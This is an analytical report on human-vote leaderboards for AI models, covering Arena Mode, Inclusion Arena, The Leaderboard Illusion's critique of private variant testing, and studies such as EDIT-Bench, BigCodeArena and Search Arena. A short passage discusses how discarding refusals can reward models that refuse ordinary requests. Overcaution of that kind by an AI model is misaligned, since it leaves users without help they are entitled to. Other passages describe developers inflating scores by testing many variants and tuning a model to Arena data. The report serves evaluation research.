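Cognition says that it no longer maintains the leaderboard but gives no reason. The most likely reason is that the company was retiring Cascade, the agent on which Arena Mode ran. Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026), published on 2 June, announced a new name for the editor and a new main agent, Devin Local, which Cognition had rewritten from scratch. Users could keep Cascade through 1 July, and the leaderboard's final results date from 30 June.

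Cascade lasted somewhat longer in the end. It was removed on 8 September, according to Releasebot's *Devin Desktop Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the product's release notes. Cognition's *Devin Local*, the documentation for the replacement agent, lists no arena mode. Falling use may also have contributed to its absence, as may cost, since each battle required two full runs. In April, the product had added an "Adaptive" option that selects a model for each task (Releasebot, 2026).

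An October update to Devin Desktop lets users view up to eight agent sessions side by side, so a programmer can still give two models the same job and compare the results. The release notes don't list hidden model names or voting as features.

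## Inclusion Arena, and who can influence a leaderboard

Windsurf's users had to open Arena Mode to compare two agents. Inclusion Arena, a leaderboard introduced in August 2025, inserts its battles into conversations people are already having in consumer apps. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Inclusion Arena* that this brings the votes closer to real use and makes them harder to manipulate. However, almost all the votes came from an app for chatting with fictional characters.

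### Battles inside a conversation

At random points in a conversation, the system sends the conversation so far to two or three models. The user sees the replies without the models' names and picks one. A choice among three replies counts as two comparisons, the winner against each loser, and doesn't show how the two losers compare. Wang and colleagues then calculate Bradley-Terry scores on the usual 400-point scale.

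A new model begins with "placement matches". It first plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, its next opponent comes from the middle of the upper half, and if it loses most, from the middle of the lower half. With 49 models, about five rounds of this halving are enough to find a rough position.

After that, the system favours pairs of models with similar scores, as the original Chatbot Arena did. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one battle is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.09 when one model has a 90% chance of winning, so the even contest gives nearly three times as much information.

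If the system only allows very close contests, though, models at the top and bottom of the ranking are compared only through long chains of other models, and errors build up along those chains. In simulations with 100 models, Wang and colleagues got the best results by allowing rating gaps of up to about 150 points. At a 150-point gap, the stronger model wins about 70% of battles. The reduction in votes needed was modest when they replayed 1.09 million real votes from Chatbot Arena. Their method needed 66% of the votes to reach the accuracy that the site's own pairings reached with 75%.

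### Real users, but mostly role-play

Wang and colleagues analysed 501,003 comparisons from two apps:

| App | Comparisons | Users | Models | Average turns per conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Joyland | 493,094 | 45,170 | 49 | 9.3 |
| T-Box | 7,909 | 1,440 | 23 | 2.0 |

Joyland supplied 98.4% of them. In Apple's App Store, Joyland AI promotes it for designing characters, befriending anime companions and "venturing into virtual dating". T-Box, an assistant with tools for everyday problems, is much closer to work.

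Joyland's votes are "real-world" in the sense that real users cast them in a working product, in the middle of something they chose to do. But that doesn't mean the votes come from work. The users probably want replies that stay in character and keep the story interesting, and a model that writes such replies well may be no use for repairing an invoice program.

The T-Box votes could support a rough ranking of their own. With about 690 comparisons per model, its margins of error would be roughly 28 points, similar to those on Arena's web-development leaderboard. Wang and colleagues plan to rank models separately for each app, but they report only a combined ranking, in which the T-Box votes have almost no weight.

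It is also unclear whether the combined ranking differs from a chat leaderboard of the same period. Wang and colleagues chart each model's win rate but provide no table of scores and no correlation with Chatbot Arena. Win rates are a poor substitute because matching strong models with strong opponents pulls every model's rate towards 50%. Inclusion Arena therefore adds a way to collect votes inside an app, but it provides no evidence yet that these votes rank models differently from chat votes.

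Joyland's battles occur at random, so users don't decide which messages lead to one. This is an advantage over Copilot Arena, where a comparison counted only if the programmer accepted a suggestion. Joyland's users may still ignore some battles, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

### When a refusal doesn't count

Before calculating the scores, Wang and colleagues removed comparisons with failed replies, such as empty or garbled text, and those in which a model refused to help. Removing refusals can favour models that refuse often.

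Suppose a cautious model refuses 20 of 100 requests and wins 44 of the other 80 battles. If the refusals are removed, its win rate is 55%, which puts it 35 Elo points ahead of its opponents. If every refusal counts as a loss, its win rate is 44%, which puts it 42 points behind. Removing refusals may help the model even more if it would have handled the refused requests badly.

Removing replies that failed because of the user's network connection is reasonable, since the model was not at fault, but a refusal is the model's own behaviour. Some refusals are right, and an annoyed user is not the best judge of them, but a model that refuses an ordinary request gives the user no help. Publishing each model's refusal rate beside its score would let readers consider both. Wang and colleagues report neither these rates nor how many comparisons they removed for each reason.

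Similarly, when a model's provider has an outage, the platform substitutes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, so the user still gets a reply and the outage doesn't count as a loss for the unavailable model.

### Are the votes more consistent?

Wang and colleagues also claim that their votes are more transitive than Chatbot Arena's. Votes are transitive if, whenever model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A also usually beats C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes transitivity and also predicts how often A beats C from the other two win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, because the odds multiply ($1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$). It cannot represent a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, in which C usually beats A.

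To look for cycles, Wang and colleagues used a more flexible formula that gives each model $i$ two numbers, $u_i$ and $v_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i v_j - v_i u_j)}}$$

If every $v$ equals 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the values vary widely, cycles are possible. Inclusion Arena's values were close to 1, while Chatbot Arena's were more spread out. Wang and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry rankings are probably more reliable for their data.

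A narrower mix of tasks could produce the same result. In the invented example below, three models have a clear order for each kind of prompt, but the order is different each time:

| Kind of prompt | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| Stories | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Maths | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Equal mix of all three | 57% | 57% | 57% |

A website that receives all three kinds would record a cycle, even though nobody voted inconsistently. An app used only for stories would record the order B, C, A. Joyland supplies nearly all of Inclusion Arena's votes, so the data may be more transitive simply because Joyland's users do similar things.

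Chatbot Arena's prompts also changed over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share not in English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The paper compares relying on old results after such a change to predicting the winner of a tennis match from a chess game. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, withdrawing one model before the mix of tasks changed reordered the ranking, because the old results no longer matched the new tasks.

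Wang and colleagues could test this explanation by fitting their formula to Chatbot Arena votes on creative writing alone. If those votes were equally transitive, the app would not be the reason. Votes can also be transitive without being good, because people who always preferred the more flattering reply could produce a very consistent ranking.

### Private testing before a release

Voters can influence a leaderboard, and so can developers if they are allowed to test several versions of a model in private and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. The count excludes specialised leaderboards such as Copilot Arena, where developers also tested unreleased models.

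Choosing the best of several scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the scores have a standard error of $s$, the best of two will on average be $0.56s$ too high, the best of ten $1.54s$ and the best of 50 $2.25s$. With 3,000 votes per variant, $s$ is about six points, so the best of 50 equal variants would gain about 14 points. In its reply to the critique, Arena estimates the gain in this case at 11 points and adds that it disappears as new votes come in.

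The critique's own simulations produced larger gains, but they are hard to rely on. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 from 20 variants. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. This is a fair objection to the size of the gains, but not to the principle that testing several variants can raise a score.

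The researchers also submitted the same small model to Arena twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored in between. Arena answered that the margins of error overlap, so the two scores are compatible. The difference was probably chance, but a developer who could keep only the higher score would still benefit from it.

New votes do not remove the gain when the variants really differ. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of 27 would be about 50 points above the average variant and would stay there after new votes. Arena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped the developer find its best model. But "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters, and another variant might have served a programmer or a company better.

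Meta submitted a different version of Llama 4 Maverick to the leaderboard from the one it released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and promised to tighten its rules.

### More battles, more data

Arena also showed some developers' models much more often than others. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles on their busiest days in early 2025, while no model from the start-up Reka appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

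The dispute over how many battles went to open models was mostly about which models to count. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave its own as 40.9%. The current text of the critique gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download but whose training data or code may be secret. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Extra battles give a developer more examples of what Arena's visitors ask, though they do not directly raise a Bradley-Terry score. Some of those questions are asked again. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

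To see how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of it. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B when trained without Arena data, and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%.

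Arena points out that no people voted in this experiment, so the results cannot show how much the model would have gained on the live leaderboard. They do make it plausible that a developer with plenty of Arena's data could raise a model's ranking without improving the model much in other ways. However, the evidence that other abilities would improve little is weak, because it comes from a single knowledge test.

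Many of the critics had a stake in the leaderboard because they worked at Cohere, which competes on it. The study began after they noticed that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely. Arena reported that in early 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

### What Arena changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that any developer may test several variants, and to mark which models it had retired. The critique had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's software listed only 47 as retired. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena, under a later version of its policy, also marked the released model's score as "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes.

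By 30 April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar label to every model first tested anonymously, but no longer specified how many new votes were enough. Arena also promised a public list of retired models and reserved at least 20% of battles for pairs of publicly available models. To get a leaderboard score shortly before release, a developer must now confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, which directly addresses the problem with Llama 4.

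The April policy still let Arena show new and leading models more often. A later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions new and leading models but still gives Arena a general right to adjust how often models appear. Arena says it reweights the votes so that these choices don't bias the scores.

The critics mainly asked Arena to publish the scores of all private variants and to limit their number, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has done neither. Developers may still test as many variants as the system can handle, and Arena still gives them the results privately. Arena now requires new votes after a model's release, which corrects for a variant scoring well by luck but not for the advantage of choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best.

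LMArena also has a commercial interest in this testing. It sells evaluations, which include samples of users' feedback, to companies and AI developers, so some of the developers it ranks may also be its customers. It promises to use the same method for every model, whether or not the developer pays. Readers can't fully check this because LMArena publishes only a fraction of its data.

### What registration and random battles can prevent

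On an open website, someone who wants to promote a model can try to recognise it from its style and vote for it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues describe three features of Inclusion Arena that make this harder. Its apps usually require registration, the system decides when a battle takes place, and it mostly pairs models of similar strength.

Random timing probably helps most. Suppose a model appears in one battle out of 25. On a website where every new prompt starts a battle, an attacker would need about 25 prompts for each chance to vote for it. If only one message in 20 triggered a battle, the attacker would need about 500. Pairing models of similar strength also helps, because a win over a much stronger model would raise the score more than a win over an equal. These safeguards are sensible, but Wang and colleagues did not test them with a simulated attack. Someone with many accounts and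 a program to write the messages could still manipulate the leaderboard.

None of them limits the operator of the leaderboard, who decides which models take part, when battles occur and which votes count. Wang and colleagues say they will phase out models that don't suit an app. This may be good for the app's users, but it also gives the operator control over the competition.

The operator may also own some of the competing models. Inclusion Arena comes from Inclusion AI, and inclusionAI describes itself on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a home for open-source projects from Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Those projects include language models. Cognition had the same conflict of interest when its own model did well in Arena Mode. Wang and colleagues report nothing to suggest that Ant favoured its own models, but registration and random battles would not have prevented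 it.

Votes from inside an app can also be more valuable to sell, because they come with long conversations or private code that developers can't easily get elsewhere. Wang and colleagues say they keep only data that users have authorised, remove personal information and plan to release part of the rest. They hope to add more apps and eventually collect millions of queries and responses a day. Even without changing any votes, a company with that much feedback could use it to improve its own models or sell access to competitors.

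Outsiders would also find it harder to notice a problem with an embedded leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discovered Meta's private variants by running about 5,800 battles on Arena's public website and recording which models appeared. In an app that requires an account and starts battles at random, the same investigation would be slow and might break the terms of use. Because the measures that keep out dishonest voters also obstruct auditors, it is more important for an embedded leaderboard than for an open one to publish its votes or let an independent group inspect them.

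## Which part of the setting changes the vote

Moving a vote from a chat website into an editor or an app changes several conditions at once. Some researchers have tried to separate their effects, either by applying the same method to votes from several settings or by changing one feature of a comparison website.

### What people look for in completions, edits and chat answers

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 500 votes from each of three settings: code completions in Copilot Arena, coding answers on Arena's chat website, and edits that programmers requested in an editor. Its main question is how well AI judges can predict human votes, but its method, TRACE, could also show whether people want different things in different settings.

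TRACE first builds a list of ten criteria for each setting, such as clarity, conciseness or error handling. A language model describes how pairs of outputs differ, and three engineers explain which output they prefer in 30 pairs from each setting. Another model call merges these descriptions into the criteria. GPT-5.1 then compares the two outputs on each criterion. The score $s_i$ is 1 if output B does better on criterion $i$, −1 if output A does, and 0 if they are equal. GPT-5.1 judges every pair in both orders, and a contradictory result counts as 0.

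Finally, a logistic regression finds the weights that best predict the users' choices:

$$P(\text{user picks B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 s_1 + \beta_2 s_2 + \dots + \beta_{10} s_{10})}}$$

If clarity has a weight of 0.7, and B is clearer than A but otherwise equal, the formula predicts that users will pick B about 67% of the time. Mittal and colleagues fit the same formula to the choices of 13 AI judges and subtract the human weights from the judges' weights.

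In completions, the judges cared less than people about clear, explicit code and more about whether its logic matched the expected behaviour. For example, one user completing a function that analyses share prices chose the version that spells out the first day's result, while five of eight judges preferred the version that treats every day alike. The judges also gave clarity too little weight in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations of the code and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

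Mittal and colleagues report only the gaps between the judges' weights and people's weights, which isn't enough to conclude that programmers want readable code in their own files and relevant detail in chat. If the judges' weight for clarity is 0.5 below the human one, people could be at 0.8 and the judges at 0.3, or people at 0.3 and the judges at −0.2. The judges also can't serve as a fixed reference point, because they received different instructions in each setting.

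Even the human weights would be hard to compare, because each setting has its own criteria. For completions, clarity includes naming a variable `user_count` instead of `uc`. For chat, the nearest criterion is how well the answer explains its code. A better comparison would score all 1,500 pairs on the same criteria and let each criterion's weight vary by setting.

With 500 votes per setting, such a comparison could detect only large differences. If the two outputs differ on a criterion in half of the pairs, that criterion's weight has a margin of error of about 0.25, and the difference in its weight between two settings has a margin of about 0.35. If a criterion won 55% of votes in one setting and 65% in the other, the difference would be just large enough to detect. Overlap between the criteria would widen the margins.

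### Five lines or a hundred

Output lengths show more directly how much the voter's job changes. The table gives medians, with lengths in characters. The intervals in the last row come from a separate calculation.

| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Input length | 2,233 | 3,490 | 1,013 |
| Output length | 108 | 531 | 5,491 |
| Lines that differ between the two outputs | 5 | 9 | 123 |
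| Outside annotators agree with the user | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| 95% interval for agreement | 66–93% | 49–81% | 52–83% |

A typical chat answer is about 50 times as long as a completion. A programmer can read every character of two completions, but few people will compare 123 lines one by one, so chat voters probably rely more on explanations and general appearance.

Mittal and colleagues chose chat prompts that resembled editing work. They kept only single-turn conversations in which both answers contained code in the same programming language, and three annotators picked the final set by hand. The answers were still very long. Models write differently in a chat window, so part of the difference between the settings arises before anyone votes.

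Annotators judged 30 examples from each setting, without knowing the user's choice, to test how predictable the votes were. The majority choice matched the user's on 25 completions, 20 edits and 21 chat answers. These samples are too small to show that completions are easier to judge, and the interval for agreement on edits includes 50%, the rate expected by chance. Reliably detecting a difference as large as the one between completions and edits would take about 100 examples of each.

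Mittal and colleagues also filtered the completion votes, keeping only those for the lower suggestion because Copilot Arena's users so often accepted the upper one. The people who cast these votes had probably read both suggestions, and the lower one may have been plainly better, so outsiders should find the votes easier to predict. The edit and chat votes had no equivalent filter, so the selection may explain the higher agreement on completions.

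### Position matters less for edits

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected the edits through an extension for Visual Studio Code. Like Copilot Arena, the extension offers paired completions and paired edits of highlighted code. Edit requests are often terse. One user asked the models to "use python style", and others simply pasted in an error message. The data include 2,672 accepted edits from 458 people.

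Users chose the left edit 50.8% of the time, the right one 34.6% and neither 14.6%. The left edit won 59.5% of the decisive votes, far less than the 86% for the upper suggestion in Copilot Arena. Both sets of votes come from programmers working in the same editor, so the contrast is good evidence that the way a tool asks for a vote affects the result. But the layout can't explain the whole difference, because someone who has just typed a request knows what to look for and has already stopped writing code.

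The position-bias formula used earlier implies that a 59.5% share for one side shrinks the gaps between models by only about 4%, compared with about 50% in Copilot Arena. Models could therefore look much further apart on edits than on completions even if users' preferences were equally strong for both.

### The same edits with tests instead of votes

Chi and colleagues also turned some of these requests into a static benchmark, EDIT-Bench, which scores models with automatic tests instead of users' votes. Five programmers wrote tests for 109 requests, and translating the comments in the code produced 540 problems in five natural languages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best of 40 models, solving 64.8% of the problems.

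The team compared the results with two other automatic tests and with Chatbot Arena's coding votes. It used Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of values follow a straight line. The intervals again come from a separate calculation.

| Compared with EDIT-Bench | Models in common | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-Bench, repairs to open-source projects | 17 | 0.32 | −0.19 to 0.69 |
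| Aider Polyglot, programming exercises | 17 | 0.24 | −0.27 to 0.65 |
| Chatbot Arena, coding | 30 | 0.11 | −0.26 to 0.45 |

All three correlations could be zero. Chi and colleagues give p-values of 0.06 for Aider Polyglot and 0.01 for Chatbot Arena, but the published correlations imply p-values of about 0.35 and 0.56.

The low figure for Chatbot Arena suggests that taking tasks from real work is not enough to make a test agree with chat votes. Both the tasks and the scoring changed, so the figure can't show which caused the disagreement. Ranking the same models by users' votes on the same edits would be more informative, since only the scoring would differ.

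One of the team's experiments does change a single feature. It gave seven models the same problems and tests but varied how much they knew about the user's place in the file:

| Model | File only | With highlighted code | With highlight and cursor position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4% | 64.8% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini | 60.0% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5% | 53.9% | 53.9% |
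| Kimi K2 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0% | 56.5% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5% | 54.3% | 52.8% |

Adding the cursor position lowered GLM-4.6's score by nearly 12 points, taking it from a tie for second place to last. That drop is hard to dismiss as chance. Most of the other changes are only a few points and could be chance, especially as the 540 problems are translations of about a fifth as many originals. GLM-4.6 may have misinterpreted the cursor instruction rather than been unable to make the edit, much as some models in Copilot Arena did badly with an unsuitable completion prompt. In either case, the information an editor sends can change the models' ranking before a user sees any output.

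### Letting voters run the code

Chat voters usually have to judge code by reading it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a comparison website that runs both models' programs and shows the results beside the code. A visitor can play two versions of a game or click through two web pages before voting. Like Copilot Arena, the site holds back the faster answer, in this case until both programs have run.

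In five months the site recorded 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. The ranking uses 4,731 votes on ten models, all from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini led, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet close behind. The ranking correlated with Chatbot Arena's coding leaderboard at 0.68. If all ten models appear on both lists, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.92, so running the code might change the ranking a great deal or hardly at all.

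Zhuo and colleagues made other changes besides running the code. They recruited 15 experienced volunteers and asked them for varied prompts and longer conversations. They also instructed the models to write complete programs in a single file, using a fixed set of languages and frameworks. Web design made up 36% of the prompts and games another 16%, and in both the result on the screen matters more than usual.

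The choice of tasks seems to matter even within BigCodeArena. Its full ranking correlated at 0.50 with WebDev Arena, a leaderboard for web applications, but a ranking based only on its basic web pages correlated at 0.68. We would expect this increase if the tasks cause the differences between rankings, but with ten models or fewer, a handful of swaps in rank could also produce it.

Zhuo and colleagues used AI judges to isolate the effect of running the code. Each of 15 judges predicted the human votes twice, once from the code alone and once with the program's output and screenshots. Thirteen were more accurate with the extra information, including GPT-4o, which improved from 54.6% to 63.8%, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The general improvement suggests that the human voters, who had seen the programs run, responded to things that are hard to see in the code. It doesn't show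 how they would have voted from the code alone, because an experienced programmer may foresee a fault that GPT-4o misses.

Two experts later ran the programs from 470 of the conversations and judged them without seeing the original votes. They agreed with the voters 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 70% that Mittal and colleagues found for chat answers, possibly because people agree more when they can run the code. But the two studies used different prompts and models, and the interval around the 70% reaches 83%.

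In 72% of the 5,557 recorded sessions, voters used a program's interface for 30 seconds or less. That is long enough to notice a blank page or a broken button, but the invoice program's fault might not appear until the end of the month.

A simple addition to the website would directly measure how running the code affects human votes. Visitors could vote after reading the code, run both programs, and then vote again. The task, the person and the two answers would stay the same, and only the evidence would change. A random group should skip the first vote, because people may be reluctant to switch once they have chosen an answer.

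### Agents on a borrowed desktop

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to agents that operate a whole computer. Two anonymous agents attempt a user's task on matching cloud desktops, and the user votes for one. Some tasks involve several applications or have ambiguous instructions. The ranking of 12 agents is based on 2,201 votes.

Wang and colleagues found "striking ranking reversals" compared with static benchmarks. In their study, users mostly preferred the agent that completed the task correctly. When two agents were about equally successful, users favoured the one that interacted better with them or corrected its own mistakes.

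If correctness decides most votes, the reversals probably have more to do with the different tasks than with voters preferring agreeable agents. An agent that handles a benchmark's precise instructions may fail when a user leaves something out. To test this, the researchers could have people vote on the agents' attempts at the benchmark tasks. If those votes matched the automatic scores, the change of task would have to explain the reversals.

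Sampling error may also account for some of them. Each agent took part in about 370 battles on average, so its win rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Agents with similar scores could easily change places in another round.

A cloud desktop is also halfway between a chat website and someone's own work. The user can watch the agent act and inspect the result, as she could in Windsurf, but the computer doesn't contain her files or her company's settings, so she loses nothing if the agent deletes the wrong folder. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a later arena for the same kind of agent, argues that whether the outcome of open-ended work is acceptable often depends on who asked for it. That person can judge the result on a cloud desktop, but it seldom affects her afterwards.

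### Search models in ordinary chat, and the reverse

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effect of the setting from that of the models. Over seven weeks, the researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models through a tab on Chatbot Arena's website, also called Search Arena, where every model could search the web. They then moved two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one with web search and one without, between this tab and the ordinary chat section, Text Arena.

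| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---:|---:|
| Battles | 544 | 315 |
| Votes for the model with search | 143 | 126 |
| Votes for the model without search | 156 | 90 |
| Ties | 245 | 99 |
| Search model's share of decisive votes | 47.8% | 58.3% |

The versions with and without search did about equally well in ordinary chat, but the version with search won more often in the search tab. Miroyan and colleagues report p-values of 0.244 for chat and 0.009 for the search tab, which match a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.49 and 0.02, so only the search-tab difference is still significant at the 5% level. Search's share of decisive votes was 10.5 percentage points higher in the search tab than in ordinary chat, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 19 points.

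The opponents changed along with the setting. Gemini with search faced only Gemini without search in Text Arena, while in Search Arena, Gemini without search faced search models from several companies. Some of the 10.5 points may therefore reflect how good those other models were.

Citations also differed between the two settings, because Miroyan and colleagues hid them in Text Arena to keep them from influencing votes, whereas Search Arena's answers normally included them. Across Search Arena, answers with more citations tended to win, and citations that didn't support the claim were associated with votes almost as strongly as those that did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Answers that used search may therefore have won some votes because they looked well sourced.

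People also asked different questions in the two sections. Miroyan and colleagues grouped the prompts by purpose and found that voters in both sections preferred search for looking up facts, although the Text Arena result is fairly weak because it is one of several categories they tested. For processing text, such as rewriting a paragraph, Text Arena's voters leaned towards the version without search. The same kind of question seems to favour the same kind of model wherever people ask it.

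Factual questions can't account for the whole shift, however. They made up 19.3% of Search Arena's prompts. Even if Text Arena had none, and search did 20 points better on them than on everything else, adding them would raise search's overall share by only about four points. The rest must come from other kinds of questions, the opponents, the citations, chance, or the expectations of people who had chosen a search tool.

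### Crossing the tasks with the settings

Search Arena's test moved models between sections, but people could ask different questions in each one. To separate the effect of the task from that of the interface, the same people would have to judge the same models on the same tasks in both settings.

For example, when the programmer pauses in her invoice function, software could record the task and randomly decide whether to show two models' code in the editor or on a chat page. When she types a coding question for the chat page, the answers could appear in the editor half of the time. The results might look like these invented win rates for one model against another:

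| Source of the task | Shown on a chat page | Shown in the editor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Typed as a chat question | 45% | 47% |
| Taken from work in the editor | 58% | 60% |

Today's leaderboards report only two of these cells, the 45% and the 60%. They show that the model does better in the editor, but not why. All four cells together show that the task accounts for most of the change, since moving the answers to another screen adds only two points. If the 47% and the 58% were swapped, the interface would be the main cause.

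The experiment would also have to account for models writing far more in chat. In half of the battles, each model could write one output, which the software would show unchanged in the place randomly assigned to that battle. Any difference in votes between places would then come from how people judge the same code. In the other half, the software would request an output in the usual way for each place, so a larger difference there would come from what the models write. Both halves should give the models the same file, because EDIT-Bench's results show that even the cursor position can matter.

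Detecting a ten-point change between two cells with 80% probability takes about 390 votes in each, or 1,550 across all four, for one pair of models. At Copilot Arena's average of seven votes per person, that would take roughly 220 programmers, only about an eighth as many as took part there. The experiment would need more people if votes from the same person were strongly correlated, and about four times as many votes to detect a five-point change.

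Some tasks suit only one setting. A request to explain an error message has no natural place in the middle of a line of code, and a three-word completion looks odd as a chat answer. The experiment could therefore explain the difference only for tasks that make sense in both settings. For other tasks, the choice of tool is hard to separate from the choice of task, even in principle, because people open a chat window when they want something an inline suggestion can't give them.

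## Live experiments that score one model at a time

### When two attempts are too many

Paired votes become harder to cast as the outputs grow. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to add online payments to her invoice program. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) reports that the median coding task takes an hour and costs $33.11 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting, and takes 26 minutes and costs $8.60 with Claude Opus 5.5. Running both would typically cost about $42, and she would wait an hour to compare the results.

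The two versions of her project would also diverge. One agent might put the payments in a new database and the other in the existing one, so her next instruction might make sense for only one version. Windsurf avoided this by discarding the losing version after each vote. If she kept both versions to the end, she would have to steer two agents and inspect everything they produced. Few people would do that for one vote if the session were as long as one Arena describes, in which a user and an agent took 140 turns and 448 tool calls to build a website of sports broadcasts.

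An A/B test needs only one model's attempt at each task. Software randomly assigns a model to each session, the user works as usual, and researchers compare average outcomes. With enough sessions, random assignment gives each model a similar mix of easy and hard tasks, and of patient and impatient users. But since users don't see two answers to choose between, researchers need another measure of success, such as a rating or what the user does next.

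### Star ratings from OpenHands

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that people use through a website, using a method called PULSE. Whenever the agent stops after a stretch of work, the chat window prompts the user to rate the work from one to five stars. If a user rates several stretches in one session, the session's score is the average of those ratings.

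The study covers more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users. Users rated about 5% of interactions, which left 1,747 rated sessions with an average of 4.07 stars. The software picked a version of the agent for each new conversation and kept it if the user came back to that conversation. Each test ran for two or three weeks. One compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and another Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Two more tests changed the software around the model. One showed users the agent's task list, and the other changed how soon the agent summarised long conversations, which it did to save money.

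### Filling in the missing ratings

To get more from so few ratings, Chen and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rating a user would give. It uses 15 features of a session, including the tone and number of the user's messages, the type of task, signs that the agent skipped testing or misunderstood the user, and whether the agent pushed code (uploaded its changes to the shared copy of the project).

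The estimated average rating for a model is then

$$\hat\mu = \bar Y_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{unrated}} - \bar f_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

where $\bar Y_{\text{rated}}$ is the average of the real ratings, and $\bar f_{\text{rated}}$ and $\bar f_{\text{unrated}}$ are the average predictions for sessions with and without a rating. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count. At zero the formula ignores them, and a computer picks the value that should make the margin of error smallest.

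Suppose four sessions received 5, 5, 4 and 2 stars, an average of 4.0. The forest predicts an average of 4.2 for them and 3.9 for 80 unrated sessions. Its predictions for the rated sessions are 0.2 too high on average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the formula also subtracts 0.2 from the average prediction for the unrated sessions, giving an estimate of 3.7. If a second model has an average rating of 3.5 and average predictions of 4.0 for rated sessions and 3.9 for unrated ones, its estimate is 3.4. The first model's lead shrinks from 0.5 stars to 0.3 because the gap between predictions for rated and unrated sessions is larger for that model.

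The forest doesn't have to be accurate, because its average error can be measured on the rated sessions and corrected. But the correction works only if rated and unrated sessions are similar enough for the same average error to apply to both. Chen and colleagues compared them on all 15 features and found a moderate difference only in the number of messages. If you picked one rated and one unrated session at random, the rated one would have more messages about 66% of the time.

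Users whose sessions have similar features may still have different opinions. Disappointed users may close the page without leaving a rating, while satisfied users who wrote just as little leave five stars. The forest would then associate little writing with high ratings and predict high ratings for the abandoned sessions.

If this raised both models' estimates equally, the gap between them would still be right, but people may be readier to rate one model than the other. The percentages in the paper's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 are consistent with 231 rated sessions for Claude and 133 for GPT-5, although Chen and colleagues say they collected at least 150 for each version. The paper does not report how many sessions each model had in total, but if the totals were equal, people rated GPT-5 a little more than half as often as Claude.

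### How much the predictions help

The appendix gives the results of all four tests, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Change | Real ratings only | With predicted ratings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
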